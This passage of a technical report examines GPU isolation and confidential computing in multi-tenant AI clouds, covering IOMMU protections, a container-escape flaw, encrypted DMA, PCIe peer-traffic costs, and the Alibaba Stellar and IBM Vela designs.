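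The processor does all of this without needing any request from the GPU, and the IOMMU checks only requests from devices. Once the attacker is root, their code can read the other containers' files and host memory, and use the host's GPU driver to reach data on the card. It can also load a kernel module that changes the IOMMU's tables, which violates the sixth premise, that whoever writes the tables is trustworthy.

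The immediate control is to update the toolkit to version 1.17.8, in which NVIDIA fixed the flaw. Giving each tenant a separate virtual machine also protects against similar undiscovered flaws. The toolkit then runs inside the guest, so an attacker who escapes from the container still needs a second flaw to reach the host.

The security company Wiz gave similar advice after finding an earlier flaw in the toolkit. Edera's *A Critical NVIDIA AI Vulnerability and The Principle of Isolation* quotes Wiz's warning that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and that shared systems need at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. Edera has an interest in this conclusion because it sells isolation software, but the way CVE-2025-23266 works supports the conclusion.

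## When the cloud operator is not trusted: encrypted and attested DMA

The sixth premise is that whoever writes the IOMMU's tables is trustworthy. With device assignment, the hypervisor writes them, so the IOMMU protects tenants from one another but not from the operator. Someone who controls the hypervisor could add tenant B's pages to a network card's domain, and the IOMMU would let the card copy them. They could also read the pages directly with the processor.

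Confidential computing is meant to free a tenant from having to trust the hypervisor. NVIDIA's version assumes an attacker who controls the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and who can read or change traffic on the PCI Express link (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). The tenant still has to trust the makers of the processor and the GPU. Availability is out of scope because an operator can always switch the machine off.

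### Memory that is closed to devices

The processor's memory controller encrypts a confidential virtual machine's private data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel calls its version TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD's current version is SEV-SNP. The guest can mark some pages as shared so that the host and its devices can read them.

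AMD's processors keep a table, the RMP, that records who owns each page of physical memory. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the IOMMU also checks this table. A device may access the hypervisor's pages and a guest's shared pages, but not a guest's private pages. If the hypervisor maps one of tenant B's private pages for a network card, the page-table walk succeeds, but the ownership check blocks the card's request.

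By default, the same check also blocks tenant B's own GPU. The guest and the GPU must therefore exchange data through shared memory. They encrypt the data first because the hypervisor can read that memory.

### One transfer from guest memory to GPU memory

When the GPU driver starts inside the guest, it establishes a shared secret with the GPU's management processor and derives the encryption keys from that secret. The GPU blocks the host from accessing the protected part of its memory and most of its control registers.

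The guest then checks that the GPU is genuine, a process called attestation. NVIDIA fuses a key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU signs a report with a second key, which is certified by the fused key. The guest compares the report's measurements of firmware and settings with NVIDIA's reference values. The tenant can withhold the key to its model weights until these checks pass.

Suppose a program in the guest now copies 64 MB of weights to the GPU:

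1. The driver encrypts a piece of the data, about half a megabyte, and adds a tag that will reveal any tampering.
2. It places the encrypted piece in a staging buffer in shared memory.
3. The GPU's copy engine reads the buffer by DMA. The IOMMU allows this because the page is shared.
4. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the piece and writes it to protected GPU memory.

These steps repeat about 125 times. The hypervisor can read the staging buffer but finds only encrypted data. If it changes a piece or substitutes an old one, the check in step 4 fails.

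NVIDIA's CUDA driver is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how it handles program data. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) later observed part of the process on a B200 GPU under Intel TDX. They recorded 17,505 decryption calls, averaging 517 KB, while the GPU sent 8.25 GiB to the guest.

The processor's work in steps 1 and 2 takes most of the extra time. Asad and Grunseid measured 9.64 GB/s for 64 MB transfers in confidential mode and 51.6 GB/s without it, so the copy takes about 6.6 milliseconds instead of 1.2. Encryption kept one processor core about 77% busy. Adding threads didn't help, because each GPU's secure session runs on a single core, and with 16 threads the speed fell to 5.4 GB/s. For small transfers, the main delay is a fixed 3 to 6 microseconds to set up the encryption.

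The paper also reports a confidential copy speed of only 3.5 GB/s and doesn't explain the difference. At these two speeds, loading the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take 14 to 40 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds normally. This is tolerable if the weights stay on the GPU, but a server that keeps swapping models or moving its key-value cache to host memory would be slowed by every transfer.

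### Admitting the GPU to private memory

Alternatively, the guest can open its private memory to a specific GPU using PCI-SIG's TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine. According to the Linux kernel's *Establish Secure Sessions and Link Encryption*, TDISP builds on device authentication and on Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts traffic on the PCI Express link. It also needs a trusted security manager on the host, separate from the hypervisor, and another inside the device.

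Admission takes four steps:

1. The host's security manager authenticates the GPU and sets up the keys for link encryption.
2. The host assigns the GPU, or one of its virtual functions, to the virtual machine and locks its configuration.
3. The guest obtains the GPU's certificates, firmware measurements and a report on its interface, and checks them.
4. If the guest accepts the GPU, the GPU moves from the "locked" state to "run" and may access private memory.

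The guest has to make the final decision on whether to accept the device. The Linux kernel's *Add pci_tsm_guest_req() for managing TDIs* describes the channel the guest uses to request the evidence and the change of state. *Arm CCA guest TDISP lock/accept flow with verification and DMA enable* (2026) proposes that, on Arm machines, the guest also check the memory ranges in the device's report before it enables DMA.

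The GPU can then read the 64 MB of weights directly from private memory. Hardware at each end of the link encrypts and decrypts the traffic, so the processor doesn't have to copy or encrypt anything. Attestation gives the tenant some evidence about the GPU's firmware, which matters more if the GPU uses ATS and marks its own requests as translated.

### Keeping the hypervisor from remapping pages

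Link encryption doesn't determine which page a request reaches. Without a further check, the hypervisor could change the IOMMU's tables after the guest has accepted the GPU, causing the GPU to read an old copy of the weights or write its results over other data.

AMD's SEV-TIO (Trusted I/O) deals with this by checking the result of each translation. The RMP records the owner of each private page and the guest address where it belongs. If the hypervisor points that address at a different page, the record no longer matches and the hardware blocks the access. The IOMMU uses a separate secure device table to determine which devices a guest has admitted.

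Intel's TDX Connect moves control of DMA translation for private memory from the hypervisor to the TDX module, a small piece of trusted software that runs on the processor outside the hypervisor's control. The module manages the mappings, and the IOMMU enforces them. Intel's Linux patches reserve half of the IOMMU's domain numbers for the module.

Both designs replace the sixth premise with a narrower one. The hypervisor still manages ordinary mappings and can refuse to run the guest, but it can't give a device access to private memory without the guest's consent. That holds only if the processor, its firmware and the admitted GPU work correctly.

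### What is available in late 2026

NVIDIA's current confidential GPUs use staging buffers. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300 among the Blackwell products with confidential computing, and the older H100 and H200 have it too. These GPUs work with either Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP.

The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its NVLink connections, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The later HGX B200 and B300 encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

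Direct access is less advanced:

| Component | Status of direct access to private memory |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | staging buffers only, as of driver 590; still unavailable on the B200 system tested in June 2026 |
| NVIDIA Rubin GPUs | NVIDIA says they support trusted I/O |
| AMD processors | current models support SEV-TIO |
| Intel processors | TDX Connect planned, with no specific availability date as of October 2026 |
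| Linux 6.19 (February 2026) | device authentication, and link encryption for AMD |

Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported that Rubin systems were due to reach customers in the autumn. NVIDIA describes Rubin's trusted I/O as a feature of the GPU, but a tenant also needs a processor, host kernel and guest that support it. For Intel machines, Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* says Intel has not disclosed when TDX Connect will be available.

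Linux contains only the first part of the software. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* describes skeleton support for attaching a device to a guest. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP (phase2)*, lists four phases: link encryption, the lock-and-accept process, DMA to private memory, and attestation. His February patches for AMD belong to the second phase.

Intel's support was further behind. *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services* (Xu, 2026) covers only link encryption, and developers were still reviewing the patches in July, when Tng (2026) replied to one. In May, developers also disagreed in the thread *iommufd/vdevice: add TSM request ioctl* (2026) about whether AMD, Intel and Arm machines should share one set of commands for the host.

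A tenant who rents a confidential NVIDIA GPU should therefore assume that it uses staging buffers, unless the operator can show otherwise.

### What confidential inference costs

Once the weights are on the GPU, a language model exchanges little data with the host, so slow copies matter less than slow commands. Asad and Grunseid found that launching one GPU function took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. The serving program vLLM needed about 185 launches for each step of text generation with Qwen3.5-9B, which adds roughly 2.3 milliseconds per step. With eight requests at once, confidential mode reduced throughput by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

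The remedy is a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of GPU functions so the program can launch them all with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph and 4% longer with one.

SGLang, another serving program, normally copies each new token back to the host while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for this copy, which leaves the GPU idle. A patch moves the copy to a separate thread, but it was not yet standard in released versions when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests.

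The table gives the loss of throughput compared with the same setup without confidential mode. All the tests used Intel TDX and SGLang.

| Test | GPUs | Model | Requests at once | Tokens in / out | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, unpatched | one B200 | Qwen3-8B | 64 | not given | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched | one B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 | 1,024 / 256 | under 1% |
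| | four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.5% |
| | eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 2.8–3.6% |
| | eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1,024 / 256 | 14% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 | 1,024 / 1,024 | 2.0–7.5% |
| | HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 | 8,192 / 1,024 | 1.0–3.6% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Asad and Grunseid's single runs varied by about two percentage points, and the eight-GPU test with 2,048 output tokens gave 4.8% in one run and 1.1% in another. The 2.8% and 3.6% in the table are more reliable because each comes from five runs per setting.

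Tests on older GPUs give similar results. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a loss of 4% to 8% on the H100, which shrinks as batches and inputs grow. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable gap in throughput, but the larger model tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. An operator who plans capacity from an average percentage could therefore run short at busy times.

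With several GPUs, larger batches can increase the loss. On eight B200s, it rose from about zero with eight requests to 5.4% with 64. The fixed overhead of each launch matters less as batches grow, but the GPUs also exchange more data over NVLink, where encryption reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18% and made small writes take about four times as long. Most of this delay occurs while the model reads the prompt, and longer answers spread it over more tokens, so the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens but about 3% for 2,048.

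The loss also depends on how the operator divides the model among the GPUs. When two GPUs shared each attention calculation, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model, where each attention calculation stayed on one GPU, the loss fell from 11% to 2% as prompts lengthened.

Confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card. Data for another server has to go through the host's staging buffers, which makes it harder to process prompts on one server and generate answers on another. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this overhead, so the low percentages apply only to models that fit on one server.

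### Known weaknesses

Staging buffers protect the contents of messages better than their metadata. Gu and colleagues examined the shared queues through which the driver and an H100's management processor exchange commands. The commands were encrypted, but the queue positions and message headers were not. A malicious host could follow the driver's activity and might cause the GPU to repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the queue positions.

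They also found smaller leaks. Larger transfers through the management processor took measurably longer, which could reveal their size. When the driver cleared GPU memory, it signed its commands but didn't encrypt them, and the completion signal was unprotected. A host that forged this signal could mislead the driver about whether the memory was clear.

Gu and colleagues reported the problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and making transfer times less revealing. They tested drivers 550 and 570, so later versions may differ. Protecting the data is difficult partly because it travels between the guest and the GPU by six paths, and NVIDIA has to secure each one separately. Direct access would reduce this risk because developers would no longer have to decide which data to encrypt.

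The GPU's protection also depends on the confidential virtual machine, which holds the keys and fully controls the GPU's configuration. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, and an attacker who uses such a flaw to take over the virtual machine doesn't need to break the GPU's encryption.

CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes three flaws in the standard for PCIe link encryption. Under certain conditions, an attacker with access to the link could make a receiver accept old, reordered or incorrect data. Intel and AMD confirmed that they were affected, and the notice lists NVIDIA as unaffected. SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* lists affected chips in Intel's Xeon 6 and AMD's EPYC 9005 series.

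AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* rates the first flaw at 1.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs local access and high privileges. A dishonest cloud operator has both, so the low score is less reassuring here than it is for an ordinary server. The flaws don't affect transfers that rely only on staging buffers, because those transfers don't use link encryption.

PCI-SIG has corrected the standard, and manufacturers are expected to supply firmware updates, which the operator installs. The guest's operating system may not notice that it has received stale data, so a tenant who doesn't trust the operator would have to rely on attestation to confirm that the corrected firmware is running.

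## What isolation costs in GPU clouds through peer traffic and pinned memory

Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card. Ordinary GPU servers rely on these transfers to exchange data over the network whenever a model is too large for one machine. IOMMU isolation can make the transfers several times slower if the operator configures the bus badly. Device assignment also forces the host to pin all of the virtual machine's memory.

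### How a network card reaches GPU memory

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets network cards move data between the memories of two servers without the processors copying it. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA extends this by letting the card read and write GPU memory. Without it, data leaving a GPU goes to host memory first, and the card reads it from there.

NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) describes how the card's driver asks NVIDIA's driver to pin a region of GPU memory and expose it in one of the GPU's ranges of bus addresses. The card then sends requests to those addresses as it would to host memory. Pinning can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA advises software to leave the region pinned after a transfer in case the program needs it again. The card keeps its access to the region while it stays pinned.

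Take the earlier example of a switch with GPU A at 03:00.0 and a network card at 05:00.0, and suppose both belong to one tenant. The card has received data and has to write it to GPU A:

| Step | Without redirection | With ACS request redirect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the card sends the write to its port on the switch, 02:02.0 | the card sends the write to its port on the switch, 02:02.0 |
| 2 | the switch matches the address to GPU A's range | the switch sends the write up to the root port, 00:01.0 |
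| 3 | the switch delivers the write through port 02:00.0 | the IOMMU translates the address |
| 4 | | the root port sends the write back down to the switch |
| 5 | | the switch delivers the write through port 02:00.0 |

On the longer path, the data crosses the link between the switch and the root port once in each direction. Data that the card reads from the GPU also takes this path, unless the GPU marks its replies as safe to reorder.

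A PCI Express 5.0 link with sixteen lanes carries about 500 Gb/s each way. With redirection, a card that sends and receives 400 Gb/s at the same time could need 800 Gb/s each way on that link, so the link would limit the card to about 250 Gb/s each way. Other GPUs and cards under the same switch would lower that limit further. VMware's *Deploy Distributed LLM Inference with GPUDirect RDMA over InfiniBand* warns that redirection can cut two-way bandwidth by half or more.

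### A server running at a fifth of its network speed

The loss can be much greater than the link's capacity suggests. Yan (2024), in *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, described servers with eight H100 GPUs and eight 400 Gb/s network cards that reached only about 85 Gb/s. The bottleneck was between GPUs and cards under the same switch. These are the speeds for such a pair:

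| | ACS on | ACS off | ATS on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host without virtual machines (bare metal) | 85 Gb/s | 390 Gb/s | 390 Gb/s |
| Virtual machine | 85 Gb/s | 85 Gb/s | 390 Gb/s |

Turning ACS off restored the speed on bare metal but made no difference in the virtual machine, probably because a guest's address for GPU A usually differs from the GPU's real bus address. The switch finds no match for the guest's address, so it sends the request up to the root port whatever the ACS setting. A 2017 vfio-users mailing list discussion, *Linux iommu issue with peer-to-peer dma transfers between NVidia GTX 1080s*, describes the same arrangement. VFIO maps the guest's memory and its devices' memory through the IOMMU, so direct transfers can work without changes to the guest, but the IOMMU has to translate every request.

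This translation, which Yan identifies as the cause, can't fully explain the problem. A GPU and a card under different switches reached about 255 Gb/s in the same virtual machine, and their traffic also needs translating. Sending traffic back down through the root port it came from probably adds delay too. A second set of results, perhaps from another server model, shows only 120 Gb/s on bare metal with ACS off, so the hardware also matters.

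The talk compared two remedies. The first, IOMMU regrouping, uses a Linux boot option to turn off redirection for chosen devices. Linux then puts them in one IOMMU group, which has to go to a single tenant. This doesn't matter if the tenant was renting all the GPUs anyway, but it prevents the operator from dividing the devices under a switch among several customers. Regrouping also seems to help virtual machines little, judging by the speed with ACS off.

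The second remedy is to use ATS on the network card together with ACS direct translated peer-to-peer on the switch. The switch then delivers the card's translated requests straight to the GPU but still redirects untranslated ones, and each device can stay in its own group.

An operator who enables ATS gives up the IOMMU's check on translated requests, which compromised firmware on the card could forge. ATS is therefore a risk even on a server with one tenant, where regrouping would barely weaken isolation.

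### Opposite advice for bare metal and virtual machines

NVIDIA recommends different settings for bare-metal servers and virtual machines. According to its *GPU troubleshooting*, I/O virtualization on bare metal can slow direct transfers significantly or even make them hang, because it redirects them to the root complex. NVIDIA therefore tells administrators to turn ACS off on PCI Express switches, which on some systems means disabling the IOMMU in the BIOS. In virtual machines, it says, ACS has to stay on and the network cards need ATS.

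A separate NVIDIA configuration guide lists the exact ACS settings for virtual machines:

| ACS control | Setting |
|---|---|
| Source validation | on |
| Request redirect | on |
| Completion redirect | on |
| Upstream forwarding | on |
| Direct translated peer-to-peer | on |
| Translation blocking | off |
| Egress control, which can block chosen routes between ports | off |

Translation blocking could have stopped the forged requests in *Thunderclap*, but it has to be off here because it would also reject the card's legitimate requests.

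These settings are easy to lose. NVIDIA's network cards come with ATS off, and turning it on requires restarting the whole host, not just the virtual machine. The ACS settings don't survive a restart, so the host has to run a script each time it boots. Someone will probably notice if direct translated peer-to-peer is missing, because transfers become slow, but without request redirect the devices can reach one another unchecked while everything may seem to work.

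AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* similarly recommends turning ACS off on bare metal and making sure ATS is on if a virtualised server uses ACS. It adds that a BIOS option to disable ACS often affects only some devices. AMD's data-centre GPUs exchange data with each other over AMD's own links, so the PCI Express detour mainly affects their traffic with network cards.

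AMD's document *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* also recommends identity mode for these GPUs, in which a host-owned GPU can reach all of the server's memory. AMD's communication library prints a warning if the boot option `iommu=pt` is missing.

The bare-metal advice makes sense for a server that one customer rents in full. On a container host shared by several customers, following it would remove the IOMMU's limits on the GPU and the isolation between neighbouring devices. None of the performance tests would detect the loss.

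In a VMware test with ACS and ATS on, GPUs in virtual machines on two H100 servers exchanged data at 396.5 Gb/s over 400 Gb/s network cards. Each virtual machine had all the GPUs and high-speed network cards in its server, so the test did not cover isolation between tenants sharing a server.

### Why the host pins a whole virtual machine

The host pins all guest memory before the virtual machine starts because the hypervisor can't determine which pages the GPU will use.

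Pinning memory takes time on large machines. *Alibaba Stellar* (Lu, Gao et al., 2025) reports that pinning 1.6 TB typically took 390 seconds in Alibaba's cloud. If the host used 4 KB pages, it had to process about 430 million of them, spending slightly under a microsecond on each. A delay of six and a half minutes hardly matters for a virtual machine that trains a model for a month, but it matters a lot for a service that starts extra copies of a model when demand rises, because customers may have to wait for those copies.

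Pinning also prevents *overcommitment*, which means assigning virtual machines more memory in total than the server has. Clouds can usually do this because few guests use all their memory at once and the host can swap out idle pages, but it can't swap out pinned ones. VMware's hypervisor, for example, reserves all of a virtual machine's memory as soon as an administrator adds a PCI Express device.

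If a server has 2 TB of memory and each virtual machine has an assigned GPU and 512 GB, the server can hold only three virtual machines, because a fourth would leave no memory for the host. A virtual machine that uses 50 GB still occupies its full 512 GB. The loss is probably minor when each customer rents a large share of the server, since the operator is likely to run out of GPUs before memory. It is more serious when a hundred small containers share the GPUs.

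Live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server, becomes harder too. The hypervisor normally copies memory while the guest keeps running, then recopies the pages that have changed. When few remain, it pauses the guest briefly and copies those. It finds changed pages through the processor's page tables, which don't record a GPU's DMA writes.

Without a record of which pages the GPU has written, the hypervisor has to assume that any pinned page may have changed. Copying 512 GB at 25 GB/s during the final pause would stop the guest for about 20 seconds. Some newer IOMMUs keep this record, so the hypervisor can copy only those pages. It still needs the GPU maker's software to copy the GPU's own memory and internal state, and the destination has to pin the guest's memory again before the GPU can resume.

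### Stellar: pinning only what devices use

Alibaba runs its customers' containers inside small virtual machines, each with its own kernel, and sometimes puts more than 100 on one server. Its older system gave every container a virtual function on an RDMA network card. Pinning was slow, each virtual function took 2.4 GB of memory, and changing the number of virtual functions meant removing them all first. On one server model, the PCI Express switches had tables so small that only 32 virtual functions could use GPUDirect RDMA.

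Stellar replaces the virtual functions with lightweight virtual devices. Lu and colleagues report that one card supports up to 64,000 of them and can create a new one in 1.5 seconds. A container sends its setup requests, such as registering a buffer, through a driver on the host. It then starts transfers by writing directly to a doorbell register on the card, so the host's software doesn't slow them down.

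The first change to memory handling is pinning on demand:

1. The container starts with no memory pinned for its devices.
2. When one of its drivers prepares a DMA transfer, the hypervisor intercepts the request.
3. The hypervisor pins the 2 MB blocks that contain the buffer and maps them in the IOMMU.
4. It records the blocks in a cache, so later transfers that use the same memory can start at once.

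RDMA programs usually reuse their buffers, so the extra work in step 3 is rare. The gain is greatest for large containers:

| Container memory | Start-up with everything pinned | Start-up with pinning on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 32 GB | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 160 GB | 37 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1.6 TB | 305 seconds | 20 seconds |

Pinning on demand should also limit what a faulty GPU can do to its own guest, because the IOMMU blocks access to memory that no driver has used for DMA. The paper doesn't test this, and the limit is fairly loose with 2 MB blocks.

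The large blocks caused a serious bug during development. A container's 4 KB doorbell lay next to a queue of GPU commands. When the hypervisor mapped the 2 MB block containing the queue for the GPU, it also mapped the doorbell. The RDMA program later ended and released its doorbell, but the GPU was still using the queue, so the block stayed mapped. The guest then reused the doorbell's address for a second command queue. The hypervisor found the block in its cache and left the old mapping in place.

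As a result, the GPU accessed the network card's doorbell instead of its new queue, which led to invalid commands and unrecoverable errors. The third premise failed in both ways, since the mapping was too wide and remained after it was needed. Alibaba fixed the problem by moving doorbells to a separate range of guest addresses that never shares a block with ordinary memory. Smaller blocks would also have worked but would have required more changes to the IOMMU's tables.

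### Stellar: a translation table in the network card

Stellar's second change replaces ATS for traffic between the card and GPUs. Normally, an RDMA card in a virtual machine first uses its own table to translate a program's address into a guest physical address, then gets the host physical address through ATS and caches it. According to Lu and colleagues, this cache holds only tens of thousands of pages.

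A test of the limit used a 200 Gb/s Mellanox card and 16 connections, each with its own GPU memory. The speed fell from 190 to 170 Gb/s for messages over 2 MB, and to about 150 Gb/s for messages over 32 MB. At 32 MB, the 16 connections cover about 131,000 pages of 4 KB, more than the cache can hold, so the card had to repeatedly request translations from the IOMMU.

The researchers chose 4 KB pages as a worst case. NVIDIA says GPUs typically expose their memory on the bus in 64 KB pages. If the card can cache pages of that size, the same number of entries would cover 16 times as much memory, so the loss in ordinary use may be much smaller.

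In Stellar, the card's table holds the final address and records whether it belongs to a GPU or to host memory. The card marks requests for GPU memory as translated, and the switch delivers them directly. It marks requests for host memory as untranslated, so they still go to the IOMMU. The table is far larger than an ATS cache, and the speed stayed constant as messages grew.

Stellar reached 393 Gb/s between GPUs on different servers. HyV and MasQ, two earlier designs it builds on, reached 141 Gb/s because their GPU traffic went through the root complex. Running Stellar inside a virtual machine barely changed its speed.

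The headline result, training that is up to 14% faster, comes from spreading network packets over 128 paths and has little to do with memory mapping. The researchers measured it in ordinary containers with jobs placed at random across the cluster. The average gain was 6% in that test and 0.7% when the scheduler placed communicating GPUs close together. In a separate test with 256 GPUs, which is more relevant to isolation, training took nearly the same time in ordinary containers as in containers inside virtual machines.

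The price of Stellar is that all the virtual devices on a card share one source ID. The IOMMU can't tell one container's network traffic from another's, so separation depends on three other things:

- The card gives each virtual machine its own registers.
- The card assigns each virtual machine a *protection domain* and rejects a transfer if its queue and memory belong to different ones.
- The host's driver controls which queues and buffers each container can create.

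With virtual functions, the IOMMU would block a request that carried one container's ID and an address outside that container's memory. Stellar lacks this second check between containers. If an error in the card's table replaced one container's buffer address with another's, the IOMMU would allow the transfer, because its tables for the card have to include both buffers. Requests for GPU memory don't pass through the IOMMU at all. The IOMMU still protects host memory that no container has registered, provided the card marks its requests correctly. The containers' GPUs also keep their own source IDs.

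Alibaba designed the card itself and had used Stellar in production for more than a year when the paper appeared. An operator who buys cards from another company would have less control over the hardware that now has to separate the tenants.

### Vela: nearly bare-metal speed on standard hardware

IBM's Vela system runs GPU virtual machines without special hardware. *Vela* (Mohan, Walkup and colleagues, 2025) describes about two and a half years of building and running the system. Each virtual machine has eight A100 GPUs and 1.25 TB of memory, and reaches the network through virtual functions on standard cards. The GPUs use ordinary device assignment, and the network cards use ATS.

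On tests that used a single virtual machine, including model training and copies between processor and GPU, performance was within about 5% of bare metal. Training across several machines came equally close. Three settings accounted for most of the improvement on a single machine:

- The host backed the guest's memory with huge pages. With 2 MB pages, 1.25 TB takes about 655,000 entries instead of 336 million.
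- The guest knew which GPUs were closest to which processor and memory.
- The GPU driver stayed loaded between programs.

Inside the virtual machine, NVIDIA's communication library couldn't detect which GPUs and network cards shared a PCIe switch, so it sent their traffic through the root complex. This made transfers about as slow as they were with GPUDirect RDMA off. In the 32-GPU tests, the best speed with GPUDirect RDMA was 97 GB/s, compared with 16 GB/s for RDMA through host memory. The gap was especially wide because Vela's link between processor and switch was a generation older than the link between switch and GPU. Giving the library a file that described the layout and enabling ATS brought the virtual machines close to bare-metal speed.

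A slow path delays some jobs more than others. Mohan and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs over three kinds of network connection. With one example per batch, only GPUDirect RDMA gave good speed. With 32, the GPUs had enough computing to do during data transfers that even ordinary TCP reached about 92% of GPUDirect RDMA's speed. A badly configured server can therefore appear to work well until someone runs a job that communicates more.

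### Faults between the IOMMU and the rest of the server

Vela's team also found that when the host's IOMMU ran in identity mode, virtual functions lost their ATS setting each time a virtual machine restarted. NVIDIA traced this to a Linux bug. The virtual functions on a card share one ATS setting, the smallest block of memory that a translation can cover. Linux stored this setting on the card only when it enabled ATS for the physical function, which it never did in identity mode.

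So an operator who chose `iommu=pt` for speed could end up sending GPU traffic on the slow path. Alibaba appears to have had the same problem on one server model but never identified the cause. Both companies worked around it by enabling translation in the host's IOMMU. Vela's team saw no significant slowdown in GPU work or GPUDirect RDMA, but Alibaba's ordinary TCP traffic on the host slowed down. That fits other evidence that translation adds the most overhead when drivers map many small buffers.

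Other faults came from hardware and firmware:

- On servers with newer Intel processors, GPUDirect RDMA failed when the IOMMU was on, until the server's maker supplied a BIOS update with corrected processor microcode.
- A tool that reset GPUs between tenants also cleared settings in the PCI Express switch without informing the hypervisor. The host crashed when GPUDirect RDMA next ran. Resetting the GPUs through the operating system avoided this.
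- The researchers could crash the hypervisor from inside a virtual machine by writing arbitrary values to an assigned GPU's extended configuration registers. An older emulated chipset hides these registers but lacks features that modern clouds need.

The last fault is also a security problem, because one tenant could stop everyone else's work on the server. The IOMMU doesn't prevent this attack, which uses the processor's access to the GPU rather than the GPU's access to memory. Mohan and colleagues say server makers often don't test their AI machines with open-source virtualization, so an operator may have to find such faults again with each new generation.

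### Costs that remain after tuning

Most of the bandwidth loss comes from configuration. Yan, VMware and IBM all got close to full speed in virtual machines on commercially available hardware. But configuration can't remove the tradeoff between checking and speed, at least on these servers. None of them combined full speed with an IOMMU check on every transfer between a GPU and a network card. An operator has to accept the detour, trust the card to mark its requests correctly, or assign all devices that can reach each other directly to the same tenant.

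Only the pages a GPU actually uses have to be pinned, which is less memory than clouds usually pin. Stellar avoids pinning the rest by using drivers that cooperate with the hypervisor, so a cloud that lets customers install any operating system and driver can't easily copy it. Such a cloud can still use huge pages to shorten start-up, but it has to set aside the full memory of every virtual machine with an assigned GPU.

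## Choosing an arrangement for multi-tenant AI serving

The IOMMU's overhead is justified only where it protects someone, which depends mainly on what an operator lets its customers run. The table compares four common ways to serve AI models, assuming that the IOMMU is on with restricted mappings and that each virtual machine has its own domain.

| Case | Who could attack whom | Does the IOMMU stand between them? | Control that decides the matter | Dominant cost |
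|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many API customers share one inference engine | a customer attacks the others through a flaw in the engine | no | the engine's own code | pinned memory and copying for cached attention data |
| Customers run their own GPU code in containers on one GPU | any customer attacks the others or the host | only between the GPU and unmapped host memory | the container software and the shared GPU driver | urgent updates that interrupt everyone |
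| Each customer has a virtual machine with whole GPUs | a customer attacks other virtual machines or the host | yes | the hypervisor, and the limits on traffic between devices | GPU capacity that customers rent but don't use |
| One customer rents a bare-metal server, then another does | the earlier customer attacks the later one | no, because each customer controls the IOMMU in turn | the hand-over | time out of service between customers |

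### One engine for many API customers

Customers who use a model through an API send text over the network and get text back. An engine such as vLLM serves all of them from one process, so their prompts share GPU memory and host buffers. The GPU's requests carry the same source ID whichever customer they serve, so the IOMMU can't use it to separate customers. PASIDs wouldn't help, because they distinguish processes and all the customers share one.

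Sharing one engine among API customers is safer than it sounds because they can't run their own GPU code, so they can't hammer memory or probe a translation cache. To attack each other, they would need a flaw in the engine that a prompt can trigger. If that flaw let them run code, the hardware would not protect the other customers' data. The operator can at least limit the damage by giving the engine its own virtual machine and GPUs.

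The engine's cache needs care even without such a flaw. vLLM saves the key-value cache for a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins with the same text. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage tier that names each piece of data by its content, so identical inputs share data automatically, even between engines. A customer must send the same text to benefit, so sharing doesn't directly reveal anyone's prompt.

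A cache shared between customers can reveal that someone has sent a particular prompt. Ozeri and Harnik, in *Inside vLLM's New KV Offloading Connector*, found that the first token arrived 2 to 22 times sooner when vLLM loaded saved data from host memory than when it recomputed the data. A customer could guess the start of a prompt and use the delay to judge whether another customer had recently sent it. The article doesn't test this attack, but it follows from the design. An operator can prevent it by including the customer's identity in each cache key, but vLLM must then recompute text that several customers have in common.

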